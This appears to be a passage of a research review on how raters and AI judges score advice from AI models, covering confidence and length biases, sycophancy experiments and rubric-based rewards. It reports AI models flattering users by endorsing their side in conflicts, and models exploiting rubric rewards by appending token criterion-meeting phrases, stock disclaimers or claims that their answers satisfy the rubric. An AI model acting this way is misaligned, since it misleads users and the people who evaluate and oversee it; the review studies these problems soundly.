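Confidence is harder to measure than length, so Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) varied it deliberately in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*. They had several models summarise news articles, describe products and write how-to guides. In hidden instructions, they told the models to answer "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to answer in a cautious and uncertain way, or to use simple or complex language. One group of crowdworkers scored each text's overall quality, another marked its errors and a third judged how assertive and complex it was.

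Texts that seemed more assertive also received higher quality scores, with a correlation of 0.68. The researchers acknowledge that the causation could go in either direction, because good texts may come across as more assured. Their hidden instruction to be cautious also told the model to write as if it were unfamiliar with the topic. Nearly a quarter of the resulting texts refused the task, compared with 3.5% normally, and those refusals would deserve low scores.

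The error counts are stronger evidence. Hosking and colleagues checked 300 sampled texts for each type of error and compared their findings with the crowdworkers', leaving out refusals. Crowdworkers missed factual errors in general, and they missed more when the tone was assertive. By the researchers' count, cautious texts contained fewer factual errors than texts written without any instruction about tone, perhaps because they were shorter and claimed less, but crowdworkers reported more errors in the cautious texts. The researchers knew what they were testing, so their own marks are not a neutral standard.

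Another part of the study suggests that inaccuracies have little effect on ratings even when someone notices them. Hosking and colleagues asked one group of crowdworkers to mark ten kinds of error in 900 texts and a separate group to rate the texts' overall quality. Refusing a reasonable request lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the user had said lowered it much less. PRISM's raters, who did quite different tasks, also penalised refusal language.

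Confident claims in advice are often about someone who isn't in the conversation. Answer A might say that the user's brother is taking advantage of them, and answer B that he could have a reason for not paying. Answer B is more accurate because his reason is unknown, but a rater who mistakes hesitation for ignorance will rate it lower. PRISM's near-zero result for caution phrases doesn't contradict this, because an answer can recommend professional help and still sound confident. The experiment with hidden instructions still needs to be repeated on personal advice.

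Sounding confident can also affect how people use advice. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* found that people gave more weight to advice when they believed the adviser was accurate, but that actual accuracy had no separate effect.

### Are longer answers simply better?

Raters' preference for longer answers may not be a flaw in the ratings. A longer answer has room to ask about the brother, mention the parents and explain how to begin a private talk, and a rater who prefers it may be rewarding those things. PRISM provides some support for this view. At least 24% of participants asked at some point for longer or more detailed answers, and only 7% asked for shorter ones. Many of the answers were so brief that a few more sentences would probably have improved them.

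Chen and colleagues controlled for relevance and coherence when they estimated the effect of length, but only as their program measured them. An answer that raises another good consideration would get much the same scores as one that repeats itself in different words. Without an independent measure of quality, the regression can't separate the two.

In *Tips From the Top*, Levari, Gilbert and Wilson (2022) studied advice between people on games, where scores show whether the advice worked. Their experiments had 8,693 participants in all. The Association for Psychological Science's *Experts Don't Always Give Better Advice* describes one in which 100 people played Word Scramble, making words from a board of letters in 60 seconds, and then wrote advice for future players. Another 2,085 people played the game, some after reading advice from one of the 100, chosen at random. The advice helped,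 but advice from the best players helped no more than advice from the others. People who received the best players' advice thought it had helped them more, even though they didn't know how well their adviser had played.

To find out why, Levari and colleagues had two assistants code the advice for seven properties, including how authoritative, how articulate and how easy to act on it was. Only the number of suggestions consistently predicted how helpful people found the advice, and that number was unrelated to how much their scores improved. The best players had written more, and their readers apparently took the greater quantity as a sign of better advice. An authoritative tone did not consistently predict how helpful people found the advice, so Hosking's result for confidence may not apply to every kind of advice.

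The experiments tested advice about a word game, so the results may not apply to advice about a family quarrel. Players had only minutes to use the advice, and The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, points out that fuller advice might have helped them more over a longer period. Someone planning for a dinner next week has time to reread an answer and choose from it. The experiments also counted suggestions rather than words, so they apply more directly to an answer with nine bullet points than to one with long paragraphs. Still, they show that people can prefer fuller advice even when it doesn't help them more.

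To separate length from quality in AI advice, researchers would have to vary each while holding the other fixed. For the unpaid loan, they could write short and long versions of both the speech and the private talk. The long versions would make the same points in more words. A separate panel would judge which advice was wiser and confirm that the long versions added nothing of substance. Raters would then see the answers at random, without being told what the study was about.

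Suppose that answers advising a speech averaged 52 points out of 100 when short and 60 when long, while answers advising a private talk averaged 60 when short and 68 when long. In this invented example, extra words would add eight points to either piece of advice, and the wiser advice would add eight points at either length. A padded answer advising a speech would then tie with a concise one advising a private talk. If the long and short versions instead scored the same, the advantage of longer answers in PRISM would more likely come from their content.

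However, padding can make an answer tedious and so hide a real preference for length. Researchers could guard against this by also having editors shorten long AI answers without dropping a point. To see whether raters reward considerations more than words, they would also need answers in which the extra words add considerations. Formatting is easier to test, since the same sentences can appear with or without bullets. Chen and colleagues propose a related experiment in which researchers would first ask people what qualities and concrete features, such as length, they want in an answer. The researchers would then vary those features and independently assessed qualities across comparable prompts.

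## Do people rate advice higher when it agrees with them?

Stock phrases of praise and understanding had almost no association with PRISM's ratings. But an answer can use these phrases while disagreeing with the user, or agree without using them. In the family-dinner case, "that sounds painful" comforts the user, while "your brother is taking advantage of you" endorses the user's account of who is to blame. To test whether people reward endorsement, researchers have to change the verdict and keep the rest of the answer as similar as they can.

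### Experiments with opposite verdicts

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested this in three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. In the first, 804 participants each imagined being someone who had described a conflict on r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where readers judge whether the writer behaved badly. The researchers used four conflicts in which the forum had found the writer at fault. In one, during Christmas at his brother's house, a man tells his family that his wife is pregnant. His brother's wife had a miscarriage three weeks earlier, and the news leaves her in tears.

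Some participants read a reply in which GPT-4o sided with the man, saying it is natural to share happy news with family. Others read a reply that sided against him for choosing a thoughtless time and place, which GPT-4o had put together from a Reddit reader's arguments. Participants didn't know what the forum had decided. They wrote a message to the other person in the conflict, then scored the reply and their own behaviour. The second experiment used the same conflicts with 801 people and varied whether they believed a person or an AI had written the reply.

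In the third experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their past in an eight-turn live chat with GPT-4o. Typical examples were upsetting a partner by going to an ex's art show, or leaving a sibling out of a party. The researchers gave the model hidden instructions to treat the user's behaviour either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite.

The table shows how much higher or lower participants scored each item when the AI agreed with them than when it disagreed. Trust was scored from 0 to 7 and everything else from 1 to 7.

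| What participants scored | Imagined conflict, tone varied | Imagined conflict, believed author varied | Own conflict, live chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Trust in the adviser's ability | +0.47 | +0.68 | +0.43 |
| Trust in the adviser's morals | +0.61 | +0.68 | +0.45 |
| Intention to ask again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |
| Conviction of being right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
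| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants in all three experiments rated advice higher when it agreed with them, whatever their age, personality or familiarity with AI. In the second experiment, believing that a person had written the reply raised its rated quality by 0.64 points. That belief had no significant effect on how right participants felt or on how willing they were to make amends.

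Agreement changed people's opinion of themselves more than their opinion of the reply. It also made them less likely to apologise or admit fault in their messages to the other person. After reading an agreeing reply, 50% did so, compared with 75% after a disagreeing one.

A difference of 0.46 points in rated quality is modest, but a reward model could still learn from it. The margin of error that Cheng and colleagues report implies that scores in the live chats had a standard deviation of about 1.4 points. If the scores followed a bell curve, a random participant from the agreeing group would outscore a random one from the disagreeing group about 59% of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a 59–41 split gives the agreeing answer a lead of

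ln(0.59 / 0.41) = 0.36

in reward. This is only a rough guide, because no participant saw both chatbots, and people who compare two answers side by side may judge them differently.

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) reported some details of the live chats only in an earlier version of the paper, released under the same title. The agreeing chatbot mentioned the other person's point of view in fewer than 10% of its messages, and the disagreeing one mentioned it much more often. Participants still seemed to find the two about equally fair. In their written impressions, 7% of those who talked to the agreeing chatbot called it objective or unbiased, compared with 8% of those who talked to the disagreeing one.

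### Does agreement win, or does condemnation lose?

None of the experiments included a neutral reply. One group received approval and the other disapproval, so the difference in ratings could reflect a liking for agreement, a dislike of criticism or both. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge this gap and explain that people often took replies meant to be neutral as approval. It is also unclear whether agreement made participants surer that they were right or condemnation made them less sure.

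Neither chatbot in the live chats gave advice much like answer B, which asks about the brother's side. The researchers told the disagreeing chatbot to regard the user as in the wrong whatever the story was, and told both chatbots not to suggest any action unless the user asked about it. Participants may have rated a blunt verdict lower than they would have rated a tactful question, so the results are probably better evidence of answer A's advantage over a scolding than of its advantage over answer B.

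### Could tone explain the difference?

Agreeing replies might have scored better because they sounded kinder. To check, Cheng and colleagues prepared each reply in the first experiment in two styles, one plain and machine-like, the other like a close friend's, with openings such as "Hey there". Both versions gave the same verdict for the same reasons.

Style made no significant difference to how right participants felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Cinoo Lee, one of the researchers, told reporters that they had kept the content the same and made the delivery more neutral, "but it made no difference" (ScienceAlert, *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*).

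The ratings themselves are less clear-cut. The effect of agreement in each style can be worked out from the regression results in the 2025 version. In the plain style, agreement raised rated quality by 0.64 points. The friendly style changed that effect by an estimated −0.42 points, which leaves

0.64 − 0.42 = 0.22

points. By the same calculation, the effect on people's intention to ask again fell from 0.83 to 0.26, and the effect on trust in the adviser's morals fell from 0.61 to about zero. These estimates are imprecise. The one for quality is compatible with no change at all, and in the final paper only the change in moral trust remained statistically significant after the researchers allowed for the number of outcomes they had tested. Still, they hint that people penalise disagreement less when it sounds friendly.

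Friendliness doesn't seem to remove the penalty for disagreeing. In the live chats, both chatbots had hidden instructions to be polite, respectful and empathic, for instance by acknowledging the user's feelings, and participants still rated the agreeing one 0.46 points higher for quality.

### How often do AI models take the user's side?

Instructing a chatbot to take sides lets researchers measure how people react to agreement, but not how much agreement people normally get. Cheng and colleagues therefore tested 11 models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Gemini 1.5 Flash, without telling them to take sides. They ran the tests between March and August 2025, so current models may behave differently.

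They used three sets of prompts:

- 3,027 requests for personal advice, each paired with a reply from a newspaper columnist or a popular reply from Reddit
- 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole whose writers the forum had found at fault
- 6,560 statements in which people described something potentially harmful that they had done or might do, such as lying about when they had sent some documents

For the forum posts, the researchers asked the models only for a verdict. For the other two sets, GPT-4o classified each answer by whether it approved of what the user had done or planned to do. Human annotators who checked a sample agreed with each other on 84% of answers when they only had to tell explicit approval from disapproval, but on 49% when they also had to identify implicit approval and neutral answers. The researchers therefore calculated their main results from answers that took an explicit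 position.

On average, the models sided with the writer on 51% of the forum posts. They approved 47% of the potentially harmful statements, with rates ranging from 22% for a small Qwen model to 71% for DeepSeek-V3.

The first set produced the study's best-known figure, that AI models affirmed users' actions "49% more often than humans". This is a gap in percentage points. According to the rates listed in the 2025 version, people approved in 39.1% of their replies and the models in 87.4% on average, a gap of 48.3 points. (The final paper gives the gap as 48% in one place and 49% in another.) The models therefore approved more than twice as often as people did. Many readers will take the 49% as a relative increase, and Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* reported that a model is 49 percent more likely than a person to affirm the user's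 view.

Both rates exclude answers that took no explicit position, which were between 57% and 86% of each model's answers and 68% of the human replies. Across all answers, the models explicitly approved about 25% of the time and people about 12%. The models still approved about twice as often, but the gap shrinks from 48 percentage points to 13, and two of the smaller models approved no more often than people.

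The human replies also don't measure how often approval was deserved. Cheng and colleagues point out that popular Reddit comments and columnists reflect prevailing American norms, and say they did not set out to define how a model should ideally behave.

To compare their instructed chatbots with ordinary ones, they also gave GPT-4o and GPT-5 the conversations from the live experiment, without the hidden instructions, and had each model write the next reply. Both models approved of the user's behaviour at rates much closer to the agreeing chatbot's than to the disagreeing one's.

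### An ordinary chatbot as a third condition

Hall and Hart tested three chatbots in an experiment that appeared online in the journal *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026. According to Jason Lee's Korean article *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (2026; roughly, "It is people who choose the AI that agrees"), each of 438 participants picked a relationship problem that mattered to them and discussed it with one of the chatbots. One validated the participant's thinking, another challenged it, and the third was a popular model with its usual settings.

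People who talked to the validating chatbot found it more appealing, enjoyed the conversation more and were more interested in using it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learned more. They also wrote longer messages and developed their thoughts further, which Hall and Hart interpret as a sign of greater mental effort. The ordinary chatbot had much the same effects as the validating one on appeal, enjoyment and effort.

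The result for learning suggests that people don't simply want agreement. Participants apparently saw some value in being challenged, even though they enjoyed it less. A rater in the same position could reasonably rate either chatbot as better, depending on whether they took "better" to mean more pleasant or more useful.

The evidence for deeper thinking is weaker. Someone whose chatbot keeps objecting may write more only to defend themselves, and people can feel they have learned something when they haven't. Lee also reports only the direction of the differences, so it is unclear how much less people enjoyed talking to a chatbot that challenged them.

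### What users approve of in real conversations

Participants in these studies talked to a chatbot because researchers had asked them to. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined what people do when they use one by choice. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, used an automated tool that protects users' privacy to analyse 1.5 million conversations with the company's assistant, Claude.

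The researchers looked for conversations with what they call disempowerment potential. These were conversations that could leave the user with false beliefs about reality, or in which the user handed moral judgements to Claude or let it make decisions or take actions that ought to depend on the user's own values. In some conversations, Claude confirmed a user's elaborate story of persecution. In others, it called someone in the user's life "toxic" or "narcissistic" based only on the user's account. Some users repeatedly asked what to write to a romantic interest and received complete messages, with emojis and advice on how many hours to wait before sending them.

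Severe cases were rare. The most common, severe risk to the user's beliefs about reality, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. The risks were more frequent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle than in technical ones.

Sharma and colleagues examined how users rated such conversations, using those that had received a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with a moderate or severe risk received thumbs-up at a rate above the baseline for all three kinds of risk. Some users who had sent messages written by Claude later came back to say they regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me".

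Unlike the experiments, this evidence comes from real users with real problems, but it doesn't isolate the effect of agreement as well. Answer A would probably raise concern both because it accepts the user's view of the brother and because it writes the speech for them. A user could give a thumbs-up for either reason. No one randomly assigned users to riskier or safer answers, and people who seek help with a love affair may give thumbs-ups at a different rate from people who want a spreadsheet formula, whatever Claude writes. The tool also flagged only the potential for harm, and in most cases the researchers couldn't see whether any harm followed.

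Sharma and colleagues suggest the result may mean either that ratings given in the moment miss what is good for people in the longer term, or that people have a lasting wish to let someone else decide. They also tested a reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. On invented prompts, it sometimes scored the riskier answer higher.

### Is it a mistake to prefer agreement?

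*Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, a letter to *Science* about the Cheng paper, accepts that replies that agree with people make them less willing to put things right, but says questions of method and interpretation remain open. One obvious question is whether a Reddit forum can settle who was wrong. In another of the four conflicts, a woman scolds her sister for telling the woman's 16-year-old daughter to cook dinner. The forum blamed the mother, but many sensible people might not. Cheng's team also picked conflicts on which GPT-4o and the forum disagreed, which may have favoured close calls.

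Cheng and colleagues repeated their test of the 11 models using verdicts from paid online workers instead of Reddit users and got similar results. The Reddit verdicts are also worth taking seriously because the forum's readers hear only the writer's version, which presumably favours the writer, and in these cases they still found against the writer. But people who choose to judge strangers online may be readier than most to condemn.

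The researchers decided at random who would receive an agreeing reply, so the agreement caused the higher scores, regardless of who was right. Reddit matters only for the further claim that people gave the higher score to the worse advice. Researchers could support that claim more firmly by asking both parties to a real conflict for their accounts and having a panel read both before judging the replies.

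Agreement can also be correct, and raters are then right to reward it. The live chats can't separate deserved ratings from undeserved ones, because the researchers deliberately chose conflicts in which either side might have a point. Their disagreeing chatbot condemned everyone, including people who had done nothing wrong and would have been right to give it a low score. The imagined conflicts have an outside verdict, but it always goes against the user, so they can't show whether participants would have liked agreement even more when it was justified.

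A fuller experiment would include both kinds of conflict. If raters reward good judgement, they should prefer advice to give the speech at dinner when the brother is after his mother's savings, and advice to talk privately when he has only lost his job. If they reward agreement for its own sake, they should prefer the speech in both cases. The materials already exist, since Cheng and colleagues drew their forum posts from a larger set that also includes posts by writers the forum judged not to be at fault.

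A model can console someone without endorsing their account of a conflict. In the live chats, the disagreeing chatbot was meant to acknowledge feelings too, which partly answers the argument that validation might be needed because people in distress can't take in anything else until they have been comforted. But the researchers chose minor conflicts to avoid upsetting anyone, and many participants had probably got over theirs. Someone who writes to an assistant an hour after a shouting match with their brother may react quite differently to the suggestion that he has a side.

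Timing could matter as much as content. An adviser might comfort the user for the first few messages and raise the brother's reasons only once the user has calmed down. A rater who scored only the first message could not tell that adviser from a flatterer. To test this, researchers could assign people who have recently quarreled with someone to one of three chatbots: one that only comforts, one that comforts first and raises the other side later, and one that raises the other side immediately. Participants would rate the conversation when it ended and again some days later. If people need comfort first, they should rate the second chatbot higher than the third both times.

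These findings don't mean that models should generally disagree more often. Sharma and colleagues argue that an AI model that replaces a user's values with its own also risks disempowering them, even with good intentions. By that standard, a chatbot that declares every user's conduct unacceptable is a poor adviser, and people had some reason to rate it lower. The challenging chatbot in Hall and Hart's experiment questioned people's thinking about their own relationships, which is closer to what answer B does. People also enjoyed talking to that chatbot less.

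## How much does the result depend on what raters are asked?

A rater choosing between chatbots like Hall and Hart's first has to decide what "better" means. The task's designer influences that decision by asking for an overall verdict, asking about particular qualities or giving raters a list of criteria.

### Best overall and best in the long run

Kumar and colleagues asked the same raters two versions of the question. The 161 raters had jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, counselling, personal training and human resources. Each read two posts from a pool of 50 taken from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum for people who want more self-discipline, and saw four unsigned replies to each post in random order. One reply was the top-rated comment in the post's thread, and another was at the 90th percentile of scores in that thread. GPT-4o and GPT-5 wrote the other two and were instructed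 to sound like ordinary Reddit users.

Raters first scored each reply from 1 to 7 on six statements. Five were favorable: the reply was likely to be effective, it was clear and thorough, it was supportive and respectful, it was tailored to the person, and the rater would seek advice from its writer again. The sixth was that the reply seemed more focused on pleasing the person than on giving objective guidance. Raters then ranked the four replies twice, first by which was "the most effective overall". For the second ranking, they imagined the person following the advice consistently over the next few months and considered feasibility, motivation and lasting benefits.

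On average, the AI replies scored higher than both Reddit comments on all five good qualities. GPT-4o scored slightly higher on these than GPT-5, though raters found its replies more focused on pleasing. In the overall ranking, the two models were about level and clearly ahead of the Reddit comments. In the long-term ranking, their lead over Reddit grew and GPT-4o moved ahead of GPT-5. The difference between the two models was not statistically significant in either ranking, so the test does not support Kumar and colleagues' statement in their discussion that raters preferred GPT-4o when they considered the long term.

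In a second study, 49 raters with similar jobs judged edited replies to 25 of the posts. GPT-5 made two edited versions of both the top Reddit comment and GPT-4o's reply, one without guidance and one following suggestions from raters in the first study. In one post, a 31-year-old man with no job and few friends asked how to fix his life, and the top comment was a single sentence suggesting that he become a fitness instructor. GPT-5's unguided edit kept the sentence and added a five-minute first step, a cheap way to start and a minimum goal for bad days.

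| Edited reply | Rank for "overall best" | Rank for long-term benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit comment, unguided edit | 1st | 3rd |
| GPT-4o reply, unguided edit | 2nd | 1st |
| GPT-4o reply, edit based on raters' suggestions | 3rd | 2nd |
| Reddit comment, edit based on raters' suggestions | 4th | 4th |

A reward model trained on the first ranking would tend to favour the expanded Reddit comment, and one trained on the second would tend to favour the edited GPT-4o reply, even though the same raters judged the same texts.

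The reversal is only suggestive, because the study was small and Kumar and colleagues report no test of whether chance could explain the change. Raters also always answered the overall question first, so some may have reordered the replies because they assumed a second question should have a different answer. Researchers could avoid this by giving each rater only one of the questions, chosen at random.

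The researchers also didn't control for length. The Reddit comments averaged 113 words before editing, 317 after the unguided edit and 120 after the edit based on raters' suggestions. These differences may help explain why one version of the Reddit comment came first overall and another came last. They can't explain the change between the two questions, unless raters cared less about length when they thought about the following months.

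The long-term ranking still measures perceived quality, because raters only imagined the months ahead and nobody followed the advice. Raters also had to assume that the person would keep following it, which rules out one of the most common ways advice fails. In the family dinner example, a rater given the same instruction might remember that the brothers will still have to speak to each other in the spring, but wouldn't know from the instruction which answer makes that more likely.

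### One score or several?

When raters give one overall score, each decides privately what matters and how much. Separate scores for each attribute show why a rater liked an answer, but someone then has to combine them. Whoever writes a rubric can decide in advance how to combine them by giving each criterion a weight.

The weight given to each criterion can decide the result. Suppose a rater scores the two answers about the unpaid loan from 1 to 10 on warmth, clarity and fairness to the brother, who isn't there to speak for himself. In the table, the first set of weights gives warmth 0.5, clarity 0.3 and fairness 0.2. The second swaps the weights for warmth and fairness.

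| Answer | Warmth | Clarity | Fairness to the brother | Total with more weight on warmth | Total with more weight on fairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (speech at dinner) | 9 | 8 | 3 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| B (private talk first) | 6 | 7 | 8 | 6.7 | 7.3 |

Answer A's first total is 0.5 × 9 + 0.3 × 8 + 0.2 × 3 = 7.5. Answer A wins with the first set of weights and answer B wins with the second, although the rater's scores are the same.

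The tipping point is easy to find. Keep the weight of clarity at 0.3 and call the weight of fairness f, which leaves 0.7 − f for warmth. Answer A is ahead by 3 points on warmth and 1 on clarity, and behind by 5 on fairness, so

A's lead = 3(0.7 − f) + 0.3 − 5f = 2.4 − 8f

The lead disappears at f = 0.3. Above that weight, answer B wins.

Even when all the criteria are treated equally, the winner depends on how they are combined. With equal weights, answer B wins by 7.0 to 6.7, but if each criterion counts as one vote, answer A wins by two votes to one. Asking people for their own weights may not resolve this, since PRISM's participants did not consistently reward the text features that seemed to match their stated priorities.

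### How a good impression spreads

Separate scores are only useful if raters judge each quality separately. The halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike described in 1920, is the tendency for a general impression to influence judgements of particular qualities. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) notes that it can occur even when there is enough evidence to judge the qualities independently. A user who is pleased that answer A takes their side might give it 7 for fairness instead of 3. This would raise its total with the second set of weights from 5.7 to 7.7, ahead of answer B's 7.3, even though those weights were meant to protect the brother.

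Ratings of AI answers provide some evidence of this pattern. In *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied MultiPref, a dataset in which people scored pairs of answers on several criteria and also chose one overall. They looked at pairs in which one answer was ahead on at least one criterion and behind on none. A rater's overall choice went against their own scores in only 0.6% of cases, but against the average of other raters' scores for the same pairs in 28.8%. The increase was similar when they used one other rater's scores instead of an average.

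A halo effect would produce this result, because scores based on a general impression will match the overall choice. Careful judgement by people who see different things in an answer would also produce it. Researchers could tell the two apart by giving answer B a warmer opening, leaving what it says about the brother unchanged, and seeing whether its fairness score rises.

Kumar's raters liked GPT-4o's replies but still marked them down for pleasing. In a later check with 20 newer posts, three of the researchers rated GPT-4o's replies higher than the top Reddit comments both for likely effectiveness (an average of 5.98 against 4.73) and for putting pleasing ahead of objective guidance (5.03 against 3.45). A developer who had only the rankings would miss the difference in pleasing.

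Replacing people with model judges doesn't necessarily remove the problem. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model assessed business ideas. Adding a sentence saying that Peter Thiel or Elon Musk backed the idea shifted the assessments by 12 to 13 percentage points.

### Who writes the criteria, and do graders agree?

The best-known rubrics for AI advice are in HealthBench, a test that OpenAI published in 2025. According to the survey *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), OpenAI developed the test with 262 physicians from 60 countries, and it contains 5,000 conversations about health. The physicians wrote criteria for each conversation and gave each criterion between −10 and +10 points. The test uses GPT-4.1 to check which criteria an answer meets.

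*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of physicians' decisions about whether an answer met a criterion. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, although they only had to answer yes or no. GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another.

More precise criteria might not have reduced disagreement much. Which criterion the physicians applied explained only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variation in disagreement. Missing information mattered more. The physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases when the user had left out relevant facts or phrased something ambiguously, compared with 13.4% when the only uncertainty was in medicine itself and 13.2% when nothing was uncertain. Even so, missing information explained only a few percent of the variation, and most of the disagreement remained unexplained. Two people who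 apply a criterion about fairness to the brother may likewise disagree because neither knows whether he repaid the money.

Physicians' time is expensive, so researchers have also had AI models write rubrics for use in training. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) had models write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, based on a reference answer. They then trained versions of a small model using a judge's scores of its answers and compared them on 1,000 HealthBench conversations. The model reached 23.9% when the judge only rated each answer from 1 to 10, 34.8% when the judge also read criteria written by physicians, and 35.9% when it read criteria written by an AI model from reference answers. AI-written criteria led to a score of 32.0% when they were written without reference answers.

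These gains are partly due to the test, because HealthBench scores answers with the same kind of rubric used in training. But in a separate experiment, training with rubrics also improved scores on multiple-choice science questions. The method worked best when the judge read the whole rubric and gave one overall score. Gunjal and colleagues found that adding up fixed weights gives more control but "can be brittle".

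They also tried using a fixed list of general criteria, such as conciseness and correctness, for every question, but it worked less well than criteria written for each one. General lists have a longer history in AI training. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) traces rubric-based rewards back to Constitutional AI, an Anthropic method that guides training with a fixed set of written principles. A principle such as "be fair to people who are absent" applies to every family quarrel, but a model judge has to work out what it requires in each one. A criterion such as "asks whether the brother has already repaid the money" leaves the judge much less to decide, but someone has to think of it first. OpenAI combines general principles with specific criteria when it tests answers against its Model Spec.

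Clearer wording can make model judges agree more with one another without making them agree more with human experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had an AI model rewrite the criteria on which five model judges disagreed most. For news summaries, agreement among the judges rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with human experts did not detectably change. On HealthBench, neither measure improved. Model judges may also apply the same criteria differently from people. In *Consistently Good vs. Occasionally Great* (2026), a model judge and human raters used the same rubric to assess feedback on open-ended work. The judge scored feedback written by an AI model higher than the people did, and feedback from teaching assistants lower.

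### How models exploit a rubric

In the simplest kind of rubric reward, a judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and

reward = total weight of the criteria met / total weight of all criteria

Gunjal and colleagues set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. A rubric for the unpaid loan might give 1.0 for words the user can say, 0.7 for acknowledging the user's hurt, 0.7 for asking about the brother's side, and 0.9 for not recommending public humiliation, for a total of 3.3. Answer A acknowledges the hurt and gives the user words to say, so it scores 1.7 / 3.3 = 0.52. Answer B meets every criterion except the one about words to say, so it scores 2.3 / 3.3 = 0.70.

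Adding "Have you considered his side?" to the end of the speech in answer A leaves the advice unchanged but raises the score to 2.4 / 3.3 = 0.73, so answer A wins.

Mahmoud and colleagues at the data company Scale AI observed models exploiting both weak judges and weak rubrics. They trained small models to answer medical and scientific questions, and checked the results with three stronger models. When GPT-4o-mini acted as judge in the medical training, the share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% at the start to 65% by the end. With a stronger judge, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. GPT-4o-mini often gave full credit when an answer met only one of a criterion's two requirements, or only implied what it should have stated.

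However, a better judge didn't fix gaps in the rubric. When the three stronger models compared medical answers using the rubric, they preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts, but without the rubric they preferred the original on 78.4%. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.07 points for completeness but lost 2.91 for conciseness, 0.85 for factual correctness and 1.02 for overall quality.

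Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the content of the rubrics was responsible. Criteria that an answer could meet by including something carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria about being correct or leaving something out carried 8.6%. Listing the facts an answer should mention is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. However, they did not test this explanation by changing the balance of the criteria, and their three reference judges were AI models, which may have their own biases.

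A rubric for health advice might give credit for telling the user to consult a healthcare provider. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can get this credit with a stock disclaimer, without reasoning about safety. *OPD Before RL* (2026) describes a cruder trick, in which models claimed in their answers that the answers were correct or met the rubric, which could get them high scores from the judge.

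One remedy is to check the quoted evidence for each criterion, as *OPD Before RL* does when it rescores answers. *RubricArmor* (2026) describes another, *Rubric Dropout* (2026), which randomly removes some criteria at every training step so that the model never trains on the same rubric twice. *RubricArmor* proposes repairing the rubric before training starts. In the example above, this might mean requiring that the advice depend on the brother's side of the story. Adding a question would then no longer satisfy the criterion, but a judge would have more to interpret.

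### Does a rubric only move the value judgement?

The usual advice in educational testing is to describe behaviour that a grader can observe. *Autorubric* (2026), a software framework for grading with rubrics, contrasts the criterion "demonstrates excellent research" with one that requires at least three peer-reviewed sources. Two graders will agree more easily on whether an answer asks about the brother than on whether it is fair to him. But the answer that tacked a question onto the speech would also meet the first criterion. A precise criterion can therefore make ratings more reliable but less valid.

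Whoever writes the rating criteria also decides which behaviour is good, before any rater sees an answer. *RubricBench* (2026) compares criteria written by people with criteria written by models. In one example, a user's financial question lacked a figure. The human author wanted the answer to ask for clarification, but the AI-written criteria favoured an answer that assumed a rate of 3% and calculated the savings. This is close to the choice between asking about the brother and taking the user's account as settled.

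Critics can reasonably object that rubrics give too much power to the few people who write them. When a user asks about a quarrel with a brother, whoever wrote the rubric has set the balance between warmth and fairness, usually without knowing either person, whereas no single person sets it when thousands of raters each choose the answer they prefer. If physicians, psychologists and religious counsellors each wrote criteria for the same quarrel, their criteria might reward quite different answers.

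But an overall rating also contains weights that nobody can see. If raters put warmth far ahead of fairness, the reward model learns that preference even though nobody has defended it. People can challenge a rubric that gives fairness a weight of 0.2, and a developer can publish the weights, change them, or ask people from different traditions to propose their own. This is an advantage when advice affects someone outside the conversation, because users have little reason to include that person's interests in their ratings.

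A rubric's advantage depends on its author stating the weights and the judge following them. Pan and colleagues tested whether judges fill in weights that a rubric leaves out. They gave six models a list showing which of two answers had won on each of five criteria. They told the models to name a winner only if one answer was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. Otherwise, the models had to leave the comparison undecided and were explicitly forbidden to go by the majority of criteria. The models handled every clear case correctly, but when the criteria conflicted, they still named a winner between 9% and 81% of the time. Whenever a model chose the same answer after the researchers swapped the order, that answer had won on more criteria.

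By that rule, answer A beats answer B by two criteria to one, regardless of how much anyone cares about fairness. Models that reasoned before answering almost never broke the rule when given simple lists of results. But when given the full text of the answers and no stated trade-off, the more recent GPT-6.1-sol still picked a winner without explaining its choice of priorities in 29.8% of 400 conflicts. These tests used answers to simple tasks such as arithmetic and unit conversion, so conflicts in personal advice may be harder to recognise.

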